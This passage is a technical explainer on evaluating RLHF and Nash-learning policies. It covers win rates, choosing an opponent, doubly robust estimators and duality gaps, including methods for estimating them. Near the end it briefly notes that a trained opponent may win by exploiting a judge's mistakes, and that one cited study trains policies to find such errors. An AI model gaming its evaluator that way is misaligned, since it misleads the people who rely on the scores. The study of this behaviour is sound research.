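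Zhang and Ranganath then trained 72 variants of penalised win-rate optimisation. They varied the dataset, the function h, the strength of the penalty, and the source of the preference probabilities (a reward model, a pairwise classifier or the judge itself). Win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70% on HH and from 44% to 67% on OASST. Nineteen of the 72 policies scored below 50%. With h as the log-odds and the weakest penalty on HH, the win rate was 42% using the judge's probabilities and 70% using the reward model's, although in theory weak penalties and exact preference probabilities should give the best results.

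Final training loss was the best predictor of test win rate. Its rank correlation with win rate had a p-value of about 0.00008, compared with 0.13 for the penalty and 0.97 for the source of the probabilities. The choice of h had no detectable effect either. A p-value indicates the strength of evidence for a relationship, not how accurately the loss predicts win rate, and the losses were not all on the same scale. Still, the results fit Zhang and Ranganath's explanation that the optimiser often failed to find good solutions.

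This is consistent with the argument against the DPO loss, because the loss in these 72 runs is the negative of the penalised win-rate objective, calculated on the policy's own responses. It should therefore track win rate when the penalty is small. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss, and suggest running win-rate optimisation with several random seeds. The size of RLHF's shortfall may be specific to this small 2023 model and its training setup.

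### Choosing the opponent

The reference policy is the natural opponent for measuring what training changed, since a policy that learned nothing scores 50%. But the reference policy is often easy to beat. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) reports win rates from 54% to 91% for eight policies trained on HH against the SFT model they started from. A score of 91% shows a large improvement over that starting point, but it doesn't show how the policy would do against other models.

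Answers stored in a dataset don't have to be generated and are the same for every evaluator. However, there is usually only one per prompt, their quality may vary, and the policy may have been trained on them.

Different laboratories can compare their results if they all use the same strong external model as the opponent. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4-Turbo. As models improve, their win rates against a fixed opponent approach 100% and become harder to tell apart. Under Bradley-Terry, increasing a policy's lead in reward from 3 to 4 raises its win rate only from 95% to 98%.

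A benchmark's name does not always identify the opponent. Imai and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates against their own SFT model, as do Xu, Ye and colleagues. Neither set of scores can be compared with AlpacaEval results against GPT-4-Turbo. A paper that reports a win rate therefore needs to specify the opponent, its sampling settings, the judge and the prompts.

Evaluators can also build an opponent of adjustable strength with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one that a scorer, such as a reward model, rates highest. If the judge always prefers the response that the scorer rates higher, and there are no ties, a single new response from the same model beats the best of N with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 20% for N = 4 and about 6% for N = 16.

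Best-of-N needs a scalar score for each response, which win rates otherwise avoid. A poor scorer may also fail to produce a stronger opponent. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a reward model trained on OASST to choose among 256 answers to each school mathematics problem. Compared with a single answer, this raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's by 1.5.

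A win rate against a weak opponent may not distinguish between policies. "Always A", "A or B" and "A, B or C" each win 90% of comparisons against D, because every response they give beats D with probability 0.9. Using more prompts would narrow the intervals around the three scores but not separate them. Against C, "Always A" wins only 30%, while the other two win 50%.

### Estimating a win rate from stored comparisons

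New human comparisons are expensive, so scoring a new policy π with existing ones would help. Xu, Ye and colleagues show how to do this without assuming Bradley-Terry. Each stored record contains a prompt, two responses y₁ and y₂ drawn independently from the reference policy π_ref, and a label z, which is 1 if y₁ won and 0 if y₂ won. They use these records to estimate P(π ≻ π_ref).

The direct method fits a preference model ĝ, samples a response y from π for each stored prompt, and averages

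½ · [ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂)].

This amounts to an ordinary win rate with ĝ as the judge, so any systematic error in ĝ carries over to the result.

Importance sampling needs no preference model. It gives each stored response the weight w(y) = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), which is large for responses that π gives more often than the reference policy does, and averages

½ · [w(y₁) · z + w(y₂) · (1 − z)].

With the correct weights, this average equals the win rate in expectation, but a few very large weights can make it unstable. Weights can become large because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If π gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the reference policy does, the response's weight is about 17,000.

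The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct estimate and adds a correction:

½ · [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · [z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)].

The last factor is the error of the preference model ĝ on a human-labelled pair. These errors average zero if ĝ is correct, whatever the weights, and the correction cancels the bias in ĝ if the weights are correct.

For example, if the reference policy in the four-response table gives A, B, C and D equally often and π is "Always A", the true win rate is 0.6. A preference model that always returns 0.5 gives a direct estimate of 0.5. With the correct weights, which are 4 for A and 0 for the other responses, the correction averages 0.1 and the total is 0.6. If the preference model is accurate but the weights are wrong, the direct estimate is already 0.6 and the correction averages zero.

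When the preference model and the estimate of the reference policy are both slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so halving both errors reduces the bias to roughly a quarter. Xu, Ye and colleagues also prove that the estimator reaches the lowest possible large-sample error if both become accurate quickly enough as the data grow. The proofs require good coverage, meaning that no response can be vastly more likely under π than under the reference policy. The preference model and any estimate of the reference policy must also be fitted on data other than the comparisons used for the evaluation. Splitting the dataset into subsets and swapping their roles achieves this.

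One test of the estimator used generated film reviews labelled by a sentiment classifier. The true win rate of a DPO-trained policy over its reference was 0.681. One version of the test replaced the preference model with random numbers, and another used the wrong reference policy. Across 500 simulations, the error became small with a moderately large sample as long as either the preference model or the reference policy was correct. When both were wrong, the error stayed much larger and hardly fell beyond 800 pairs. This confirms that the estimator can tolerate a bad preference model if the reference policy is correct. The test doesn't cover cyclic preferences, because a classifier that scores reviews one at a time cannot produce them.

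A Bradley-Terry model may correctly estimate the win rate against the reference policy even if preferences are cyclic. According to the proposition of Munos and colleagues discussed earlier, the best fit reproduces each response's average probability of winning against the responses in the data. If those responses come from the reference policy, these averages are enough to calculate the win rate against it. A sufficiently flexible reward model with unlimited data would therefore give the right answer for this opponent, but it can be wrong about others, as it was when it predicted ties within the cycle.

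Importance weights require the probability of each full response, which is unavailable for many commercial models. Schweisthal and colleagues avoid this problem for best-of-N policies. If a stored response scores higher than a fraction F of the model's responses and there are no ties, its weight is approximately N · F^(N−1). The evaluator can estimate F by drawing and scoring more responses. For N = 4, a response in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.5 and one at the top has 4. Schweisthal and colleagues also extend their doubly robust estimator to win rates from stored pairs, again without Bradley-Terry, but their experiments use only scalar rewards.

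Coverage deteriorated quickly in these experiments. With 3,973 prompts, the weighted data for N = 256 were equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted prompts. The doubly robust method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy in only 75% to 90% of repetitions, depending on the model and scorer. Importance sampling alone came closer, at 92% to 95%, but its intervals were much wider. If the opponent is not the policy that supplied the second response in each pair, every weight also needs a ratio for the opponent, which can reduce the usable data further.

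## The duality gap: distance from a Nash equilibrium

A policy's win rate depends on which opponent the evaluator picks. The duality gap removes this choice by measuring each policy against the opponent that beats it most often. It comes from game theory, which treats choosing a policy and choosing an opponent as moves in one game.

### The preference game

Two players each choose a policy. The policies answer the same prompts, a judge compares their answers to each prompt, and each player's payoff is its policy's win rate. The payoffs P(π ≻ π') and P(π' ≻ π) sum to 1, so any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. The game is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies under the same rules.

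The best response to π is the policy that beats it most often, and the win rate of π against that opponent is its worst-case win rate. Munos and colleagues look for the policy whose worst-case win rate is highest:

π* = argmax_π min_π' P(π ≻ π').

If each player had to pick a single response, moving second would be a large advantage. In the four-response table, whoever picks first wins at most 30% of the time, since every response loses to another at least 70% of the time. Randomising removes this advantage. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games in which players choose probabilities over a finite set of options. It proves that

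max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π') = min_π' max_π P(π ≻ π').

The left side is the win rate a player can guarantee when the opponent sees its policy first, and the right side is the win rate it can guarantee when it sees the opponent's policy first. Language models meet the condition because they have a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length.

This common value is one half because the game is symmetric. A player who moves second can copy the first player's policy, and a policy wins exactly half its comparisons with itself. The second player can therefore guarantee at least one half, and the first player can guarantee at most one half. Since the two amounts are equal, both are one half.

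A policy that attains the maximum wins at least half the time against every opponent, and we call it a Nash policy. If both players use one, neither can do better by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

The argument assumes that players can use any mixture of responses. Suppose they could only choose among the three dice policies described earlier. Each of them loses to another more than half the time, so none is a Nash policy. Choosing one of the three dice at random would not lose to any of them more than half the time, but that mixture is not one of the allowed policies. A neural network can also represent only some policies, so it may be unable to represent the Nash policy of the full game.

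### From voting theory to language models

Social choice theorists have studied the same object since the 1960s. They call it a maximal lottery, a random draw over candidates that no other candidate or draw beats on average, measured by majority margin.

The idea reached machine learning through duelling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) extends the problem to choices that depend on context, the way a response depends on a prompt. It defines a von Neumann winner as a randomised policy that beats or ties every policy in a given set, and shows that one always exists.

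Other definitions of a winner are less useful when preferences cycle. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) compares the von Neumann winner with the Borda and Copeland winners. The Borda winner has the highest probability of beating a randomly chosen option, and the Copeland winner beats the most options. A, B and C tie under both definitions in our table, so neither definition distinguishes "Always A" from the even mix of all three. If one response beats every other more than half the time, the Nash policy always gives that response.

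Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models and called it Nash learning from human feedback. In their example with three responses, 32% of people always prefer the second response to the first, 34% the first to the third, and 34% the third to the second. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on all pairs equally often gives the first response a slightly higher reward than the other two, so a policy that maximises reward always gives the first response. People prefer the second response to the first 66% of the time. The Nash policy gives the three responses with probabilities 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32.

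If the first group grew from 32% to 35% of the population and the other two shrank by equal amounts, the reward maximiser would switch entirely to the second response. The Nash probabilities would move by only a few percentage points.

### Definition and short form

The duality gap of π is the highest win rate any opponent can get against π, minus the lowest win rate π can get against any opponent:

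DualGap(π) = max_π' P(π' ≻ π) − min_π'' P(π ≻ π'').

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) uses this definition. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the gap as the way to assess how close a policy is to the Nash policy.

The two terms describe the same opponent. Since P(π ≻ π'') = 1 − P(π'' ≻ π), the policy that π does worst against is the one that does best against π. The second term is therefore 1 minus the first, and

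DualGap(π) = 2 max_π' P(π' ≻ π) − 1.

The maximum over policies also reduces to a maximum over single responses. Write P(y ≻ π) for the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. An opponent's win rate is then Σ_y π'(y) · P(y ≻ π), which is an average of these probabilities, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. An opponent that always gives the response with the largest P(y ≻ π) does at least as well as any mixture, so

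DualGap(π) = 2 max_y P(y ≻ π) − 1.

A Nash policy may have to randomise, but a best response to a known policy never has to. The gap ranges from 0, exactly when no response beats π more than half the time, to 1, when some response always beats it. A gap of 0.2 means that the best response wins 60% of comparisons against π. Evaluators cannot list every response a language model could give, so they have to approximate the best response's win rate.

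The table below applies the formula to the example policies and to an even mix of all four responses. The middle columns give the probability that each response beats the policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.3 | **0.7** | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A or B | **0.6** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A, B or C | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** | 0.1 | 0 |
| A, B, C or D | **0.6** | **0.6** | **0.6** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

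The gap distinguishes the three policies that had equal average reward and equal win rates against D. The best response to a policy can be one that the policy itself gives. For example, the best response to "A or B" is A, which ties with itself and beats B. The even mix of all four responses has the same gap, but because it gives D a quarter of the time. It helps to report the best response along with the gap, since the gap alone is not enough to tell which of these faults a policy has.

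### The gap when Bradley-Terry holds

If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the response with the highest reward is the best response to every policy. Let a policy always give one response, and let Δ be the amount by which that response's reward falls short of the highest. The best response wins with probability σ(Δ), so

DualGap(π) = 2σ(Δ) − 1 = tanh(Δ/2).

The gap is about 0.10 for a shortfall of 0.2, 0.46 for a shortfall of 1, and 0.91 for a shortfall of 3. When the shortfall is small, the gap is roughly half of it. Because the gap rises with the shortfall, ranking by gap gives the same order as ranking by reward for policies that always give one response to a single prompt.

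If the policy randomises, its gap is the average of tanh(Δ/2) over its responses. The tanh limits the penalty for a very bad response to 1, whereas average reward has no such limit, so the two scores can rank policies differently when the policies randomise or answer many prompts.

In the earlier example with rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, the choice of allowed opponents changes which policy has the smaller gap. If any opponent is allowed, the policy that mixes the reward-0 and log 9 responses has a gap of 0.53, and its rival, which always gives the log 2 response, has a gap of 0.64. The rival's gap is larger because a policy that always gives the log 9 response beats both, but beats the rival more often. If the only opponents allowed are these two policies and mixtures of them, the rival has a gap of 0 and the mixed policy has a gap of about 0.01, since the rival wins just over half of their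 comparisons. A reported gap is therefore meaningful only if the allowed opponents are also stated.

### The regularised game

The game can also include the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for it. The preference model may be more accurate on responses that the reference policy tends to give, and the reference policy may be known to be safe. In their regularised game both players pay the penalty, so the first player's payoff is

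J_τ(π, π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

The second player's payoff is J_τ(π', π). The two payoffs still sum to 1, and the value of the game is still one half. Each policy must give only responses that the reference policy can give, or its penalty would be infinite.

This game has exactly one Nash policy. Suppose π* and π₂ were two different Nash policies. Then π₂ would get a payoff of at least one half against π*, the most any policy can get against it, so π* and π₂ would both be best responses to π*. But against a fixed opponent, the payoff is a linear function of the player's probabilities minus a strictly convex penalty, so it has only one maximum.

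Without the penalty, the argument for uniqueness fails. If two paraphrases tie with each other and beat everything else, any mixture of them is a Nash policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) states that the equilibrium of the plain game is also unique, but such ties are counterexamples.

The regularised Nash policy satisfies

π*_τ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*_τ)/τ).

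The regularised Nash policy increases the reference policy's probability of giving responses that do well against the regularised equilibrium. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B, C and D equally often. By symmetry, A, B and C stay equally likely, and each is e^(0.4/τ) times as likely as D. With τ = 0.1, the regularised Nash policy gives D 0.6% of the time and has a plain duality gap of 0.005. With τ = 0.4, it gives D 11% of the time and the gap is 0.09. With τ = 1, the figures are 18% and 0.15. Wang and colleagues note more generally that stronger regularisation speeds up training but moves its target away from the equilibrium of the original game.

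No response y beats the regularised Nash policy with probability above 0.5 + τ · log(1/π_ref(y)), because an opponent that always gives y incurs a penalty of τ · log(1/π_ref(y)). For a short list of responses, a small τ makes this a strong guarantee. But suppose the best response is 200 tokens long and the reference policy gives each token a probability of 0.5. The logarithm is then about 139, and τ would have to be below 0.0004 to guarantee a gap under 0.1. The actual gap may be much smaller, but the bound is weak for long responses.

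The regularised Nash policy also differs from the optimal policy under standard training, even if Bradley-Terry holds and τ is the same. Take two responses with rewards 2 and 0, a reference policy that gives each half the time, and τ = 1. Maximising reward minus the penalty gives the better response 88% of the time, while the regularised Nash policy gives it only 59% of the time. The policies differ because the effect of τ depends on the scale of the payoff. The rewards differ by 2, but the two responses' chances of beating any given policy differ by only 0.38. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, note that using the log-odds of winning as the payoff would remove the discrepancy. Under Bradley-Terry, the game would then split into two separate problems of maximising penalised reward.

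### The regularised duality gap

The regularised gap has the same definition, with J_τ in place of the win rate:

DualGap_τ(π) = max_π' J_τ(π', π) − min_π'' J_τ(π, π'') = 2 max_π' J_τ(π', π) − 1.

The penalty means that a single response no longer suffices as the best response. To find the maximum, set aside the penalty on π, which the opponent cannot affect. The opponent maximises

Σ_y π'(y) · P(y ≻ π) − τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

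Define Z as the average of exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) over responses y from the reference policy, and let π̂(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)/Z. Taking logarithms gives

P(y ≻ π) = τ · log(π̂(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ · log Z.

Substituting this into the opponent's objective turns it into

τ · log Z − τ · KL(π' ‖ π̂).

The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π' = π̂. So π̂ is the best response, and its value is

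τ · log E_{y∼π_ref} exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

Adding back the penalty on π gives the full gap for one prompt:

DualGap_τ(π) = 2 [τ · log E_{y∼π_ref} exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) + τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] − 1.

The first term inside the brackets is a soft maximum. As τ approaches 0, it approaches the largest P(y ≻ π) among responses the reference policy can give, so the formula reduces to the short form of the plain gap. As τ grows, it approaches the ordinary average, which is the reference policy's win rate against π. The strength of the penalty therefore determines whether the opponent resembles a best response or the reference policy.

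With the reference policy that gives all four responses equally often, the example policies have these gaps:

| Policy | Plain gap | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.40 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| A or B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| A, B or C | 0 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| A, B, C or D (reference) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

At τ = 0.4, the reference policy has a smaller gap than "A, B or C", even though "A, B or C" is the Nash policy of the plain game. The gap of "Always A" exceeds 1 because the policy's own penalty has no fixed upper limit. In the plain game, a gap can't exceed 1. The gap of "A or B" falls at τ = 0.1 because the penalty also applies to the opponent. Regularised gaps are therefore comparable only when τ and the reference policy are the same, and a small gap doesn't guarantee that a policy is hard to beat.

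### Divergence from a known Nash policy

Theoretical work often measures progress by the KL divergence between the Nash policy and the trained policy. Munos and colleagues prove that after T exact updates of their algorithm, Nash-MD, KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.02 after about 40,000 updates.

Computing this divergence requires the Nash policy. That policy is easy to find in a table of four responses, but an evaluator who already had it for a language model would have little need to train another policy. The duality gap doesn't require the Nash policy, since its definition refers only to π and its opponents.

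The two measures can also disagree. Suppose there are only two responses, and the first beats the second with probability 0.501. The Nash policy always gives the first. A policy that always gives the second has a gap of only 0.002, but its divergence from the Nash policy is infinite because it never gives the first.

The same thing happens in the regularised game. With τ = 0.1 in our example, "A, B or C" has a regularised gap of only 0.001, but KL(π*_τ ‖ π) is infinite because the regularised Nash policy gives D 0.6% of the time and "A, B or C" never does. In the other direction, KL(π ‖ π*_τ) is only 0.006. Zhou and colleagues prove an identity that explains why this direction behaves better: when π plays against π*_τ, its payoff falls short of one half by exactly τ · KL(π ‖ π*_τ). The best response does at least as well as π*_τ, so

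DualGap_τ(π) ≥ 2τ · KL(π ‖ π*_τ).

A small gap therefore limits this divergence, but only loosely when τ is small. If τ is 0.01, a gap of 0.02 is compatible with a divergence as large as 1.

A small divergence does guarantee a small gap. In the plain game, Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small, implies that the gap is at most √(2 · KL(π* ‖ π)). If the divergence from a Nash policy is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.2. Zhou and colleagues also derive an upper bound for the regularised gap, but it contains the square of the number of possible responses, which makes it too large to be useful for a language model.

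The duality gap is better for evaluation than divergence from the equilibrium policy, because it measures how much worse the policy performs by differing from the equilibrium, while divergence also counts differences that don't make it perform worse.

### Factors of two and competing names

Published gaps often differ by a factor of two because some authors count the shortfall of one player and others count both. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines suboptimality as one half minus the worst-case value of the regularised game, and also calls this the exploitability gap. It is half the duality gap. In the plain game, the measures compare as follows for a policy whose best response wins 55% of the time:

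| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Worst-case win rate | 0.45 |
| One-sided suboptimality or exploitability | 0.05 |
| Duality gap | 0.10 |
| Duality gap if a win pays +1 and a loss −1 | 0.20 |

As an alternative, Cai and colleagues describe subtracting one half from every payoff. This makes the payoffs sum to zero but leaves the gap unchanged.

The phrase "ε-approximate Nash policy" is ambiguous for the same reason. Ye and colleagues use it when the one-sided shortfall is at most ε, and show that the duality gap is then at most 2ε. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses it when the duality gap itself is at most ε. The symbol for the penalty also varies. Ye and colleagues write 1/η, Munos and colleagues write τ, and Zhou and colleagues write β.

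Wang and colleagues use another definition of "duality gap". They add up how much each player could gain if its payoff continued in a straight line from the current policy. In the plain game, payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities, so their gap equals the ordinary one. In the regularised game, the payoff curves downwards, so the straight line overestimates the gain, making their gap at least as large as the regularised gap above.

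### Averaging over prompts

With more than one prompt, the opponent can choose a different best response for each, because a policy's answer to one prompt doesn't constrain its answer to another. The gap is therefore

DualGap(π) = 2 E_x[max_y P(y ≻ π | x)] − 1,

which is the average of the gaps on the individual prompts. The maximum has to be inside the average. Suppose that the best response to half the prompts is a short answer that wins 70% of the time, and that the best response to the other half is a long answer that also wins 70%. If each style wins only 30% on the other half, an opponent that always uses one style wins 50% overall. A comparison with these two opponents would suggest a gap of 0, but the actual gap is 0.4.

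An average gap of 0 means that the gap is 0 on every prompt that can occur. Any other average doesn't show how the gap varies between prompts, since a gap of 0.2 on every prompt has the same average as a gap of 0.4 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. For the regularised gap, one computes the whole expression in brackets, including the logarithm, for each prompt before averaging.

### The average policy and the last checkpoint

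Many training methods for this game use self-play, in which the policy trains against itself or its earlier versions. For some of these methods, the theoretical guarantees apply only to the average of all the policies produced during training. To sample from this average policy, one picks a past checkpoint at random and uses it to answer the prompt.

The average policy can be much better than any checkpoint in it. Suppose training starts with "Always A" and each new policy is the best response to the last. The policies then cycle through A, C and B, and every checkpoint has a gap of 0.4. After any multiple of three steps, the average policy is an even mix of A, B and C, with a gap of 0. The theorem about the average holds, but anyone who deploys the last checkpoint gets a policy that loses 70% of comparisons with its best response.

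Averaging the checkpoints' weights takes less memory than storing every checkpoint, but it does not produce the average policy. Munos and colleagues tried a moving average of the weights as the training opponent. They note that this is only an approximation, with no guarantee, because a network's output probabilities are not linear in its weights.

Zhang and colleagues bound the regularised gap of the average policy. After T updates, the bound is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many updates. For the last policy, they instead bound the divergence from the regularised Nash policy, in proportion to 1/T. Both results assume that no policy produced during training moves too far from the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this assumption.

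Zhou and colleagues prove that their algorithm's last policy reaches a plain duality gap of at most ε after a number of exact updates roughly proportional to 1/ε. The theorem requires a reference policy that gives every possible response equally often. It also requires a step size that shrinks as the number of possible responses grows, so it would call for an astronomical number of updates for a language model. In their simulations, where the gap can be computed, the last policy converges quickly. For the language models they trained, they report win rates against the reference policy and between checkpoints, which do not establish how small the gap is.

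## Estimating the duality gap of a language model

Computing the duality gap exactly requires knowing how often every possible response beats π. This is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 texts of 200 tokens. An evaluator can instead find a strong opponent and measure how often it wins. If the opponent wins a share w of its comparisons with π, the gap is at least 2w − 1, because the best possible opponent wins at least as often.

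### Searching a pool of candidates

The simplest procedure looks for the best response in a finite pool:

1. For each prompt, collect N candidate responses.
2. Draw m responses from π and have the judge compare every candidate with each of them, in both orders.
3. Choose the candidate with the highest win rate.
4. Draw new responses from π, compare only the chosen candidate with them, and record its win rate w.
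5. Average 2w − 1 over the prompts.

With 64 candidates and 25 responses from π, the second step takes 1,600 comparisons per prompt, or 3,200 judge calls. For 100 prompts, that comes to 320,000 calls, and each candidate's win rate still has a standard error of up to 0.1. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same difficulty about a training method that relies on these win rates, and calculates that estimating one response's win rate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 queries. A preference model that returns a probability instead of a verdict needs fewer, because the only remaining noise comes from sampling responses from π.

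Comparing every pair of the 64 candidates takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt, or 4,032 calls if each pair is compared in both orders. The full table is worth building if the evaluator wants to score several policies that choose among the same candidates or compute an equilibrium over them, but it is not needed to score a single policy.

The pool must contain responses that π would not give. If π is "Always A" in the four-response table, every sample from π is A, which ties with itself, so the estimated gap is 0 instead of 0.4. Samples from a reference policy that gives all four responses would soon include C. Stronger models and human writers can supply candidates that the reference policy rarely produces.

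Even a varied pool misses responses, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the reference policy gives a winning response 1% of the time. That response has a 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%, chance of appearing among 64 samples, and it takes 299 samples to raise the chance to 95%. If it beats π 70% of the time and all other responses tie with π, the true gap is 0.4, but the average estimate from 64 samples would be 0.19, even with perfectly accurate scores.

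Any particular wording of a long answer has a probability far below 1%, but many wordings may do equally well against π, and the search needs to find only one of them. The best of 64 samples is typically in the top 1% or so of what the reference policy writes, so the search will usually miss better answers that the reference policy gives once in ten thousand attempts.

### Why the highest score is too high

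Noise in the scores has the opposite effect. Suppose π is a Nash policy and all 64 candidates tie with it, so the true gap is 0. If each candidate's score has an independent standard error of 0.1, the highest of the 64 will be about 0.73 on average, and the estimated gap will be about 0.47.

Adding prompts doesn't help, because the same error occurs on every prompt. A thousand prompts would still produce a false gap of 0.47, with a narrow confidence interval around it. More comparisons per candidate would reduce the error, but getting it down to 0.05 would take about 2,200 comparisons for each candidate on each prompt.

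The new comparisons in step 4 are a much cheaper remedy. They played no part in the choice, so on average they give the chosen candidate's true win rate. That can't exceed the highest true win rate in the pool, so the estimate no longer errs upwards on average. The table shows the expected results with 64 candidates and a standard error of 0.1:

| Candidates | True gap | Scored on the comparisons used to choose | Scored on new comparisons |
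|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 tie with π | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| One wins 70%, the other 63 tie | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The estimate in the last row is low because the noisy first round picks the right candidate only 38% of the time. On average, the two estimates lie on either side of the gap within the pool. If the estimates are far apart, the evaluator can keep the best eight candidates, compare them again to choose one, and score that one on a third set of comparisons.

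Scoring the chosen candidate takes few comparisons. With one new comparison on each of 500 prompts, the standard error of the gap is at most about 0.045, twice that of the win rate.

### Training an opponent

An evaluator can train a second policy to beat π instead of collecting candidates. The evaluator freezes π, starts the opponent from π or another model, and rewards the opponent when the judge prefers its response. The opponent's win rate on fresh prompts gives a lower bound on the gap.

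This method comes from research on exploitability in games. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues used search and reinforcement learning to train approximate best responses. In small games, their estimates converged to the exact exploitability. In large games, where the exact value is impractical to compute, their method learned to exploit an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system.

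Training an opponent to beat a fixed policy is easier than finding an equilibrium, because the policy it plays against does not change during training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against a frozen agent in the bluffing game liar's poker, and notes that a compact network is enough for this reason. The preference game is even simpler, since each round consists of one response y, with reward P(y ≻ π). Existing methods can train the opponent. Zhang, Yu and colleagues point out that one of them, IPO, already looks for the best response to a fixed policy, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

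An experiment in a different kind of game suggests that the opponent need not be larger than the model it plays. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit a frozen GPT-OSS-120B in a game about splitting resources. The smaller model did poorly at first and began to exploit the larger one only after about 50 training steps, so a shorter run would have missed the weakness.

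A trained opponent can fall far short of the best response. Wang and colleagues trained one version of Gemma-2B for safety with three rounds of self-play and another without self-play on the same number of prompts. GPT-4o compared each version with the supervised model they had started from. With ties counted as half a win, the version without self-play won 57% of comparisons and the self-play version won 85%. The first result alone gives a lower bound of 0.14 on the starting model's duality gap, and the second raises that bound to 0.70.

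Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to overfitting to the opponent. They trained with a small preference model as the judge, so some of what the policy learned may not have improved its responses as judged by GPT-4o. Either way, one failed attempt to beat π is weak evidence that π's duality gap is small.

Training several opponents with different starting models and penalties makes the search more thorough, but choosing the one with the highest score again biases the estimate upward. If 20 opponents are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 2.2 points, the highest score will overstate the gap by about 0.08. The evaluator should therefore choose the opponent on one set of prompts and report its win rate on another.

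Training the opponent takes most of the compute, and the evaluator has to repeat it for every policy. Testing the opponent on 500 prompts takes only 1,000 judge calls. The opponent may also learn to win by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which would make the estimated gap too high as a measure of human preferences. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) deliberately trains policies to find such mistakes.

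### Estimating the regularised gap from samples

The regularised gap needs no search, since the formula derived earlier for a single prompt already accounts for the best response:

DualGap_τ(π) = 2 [τ · log E_{y∼π_ref} exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) + τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] − 1.

To estimate the first term, the evaluator draws N responses from the reference policy and estimates each one's win rate p_i against π. Each response gets the weight exp(p_i/τ), and the estimate is τ times the logarithm of the average weight. For the second term, the evaluator draws responses from π and averages log π(y) − log π_ref(y). This requires the probability of each full response under both models.

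With 64 reference samples and 25 responses from π, there are 3,200 judge calls per prompt, the same number as in the pool search.

The weights can differ by a factor of up to e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and 10^43 at τ = 0.01, so a few responses can dominate the average. If 63 of 64 samples tie with π and one wins 90% of the time, the weighted sample at τ = 0.1 is equivalent to about 4.5 equally weighted responses.

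Two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, as in the pool search. A finite sample makes the estimate too low on average because the logarithm is concave, so missing the high-weight responses lowers it by more than over-representing them raises it. Noise in the win rates makes the estimate too high on average because the exponential amplifies upward errors more than downward ones. If all 64 candidates tie with π and each score has a standard error of 0.1, noise adds about 0.10 to the estimated gap at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01 it adds almost 0.4, close to the 0.47 it adds in the plain game.

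Here too, we can use one set of comparisons to turn the weights into an opponent that picks candidate i with probability q_i, and a second set to measure that opponent's win rate. Subtracting the opponent's penalty, τ · Σ q_i log(N q_i), from this win rate gives an estimate of the first term that is no longer too high on average.

A larger τ makes the estimate more stable partly because rare responses then add less to the gap. If all other responses tie with π, the response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time and that beats π 70% of the time adds 0.4 to the plain gap. It adds only 0.012 to the regularised gap at τ = 0.1, because the penalty for relying on it outweighs the extra wins. At τ = 0.01 it adds 0.31, and an estimate from a sample of 64 responses that misses it again includes none of that amount.

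The divergence term can also hide how well π does against opponents. If π's divergence from the reference policy is 10, this term adds 2 to the gap at τ = 0.1, twice the largest possible plain gap. Reporting the two terms separately shows whether π has a large regularised gap because opponents beat it or because it has moved away from the reference policy.

### Coverage and the Best-of-Nash method

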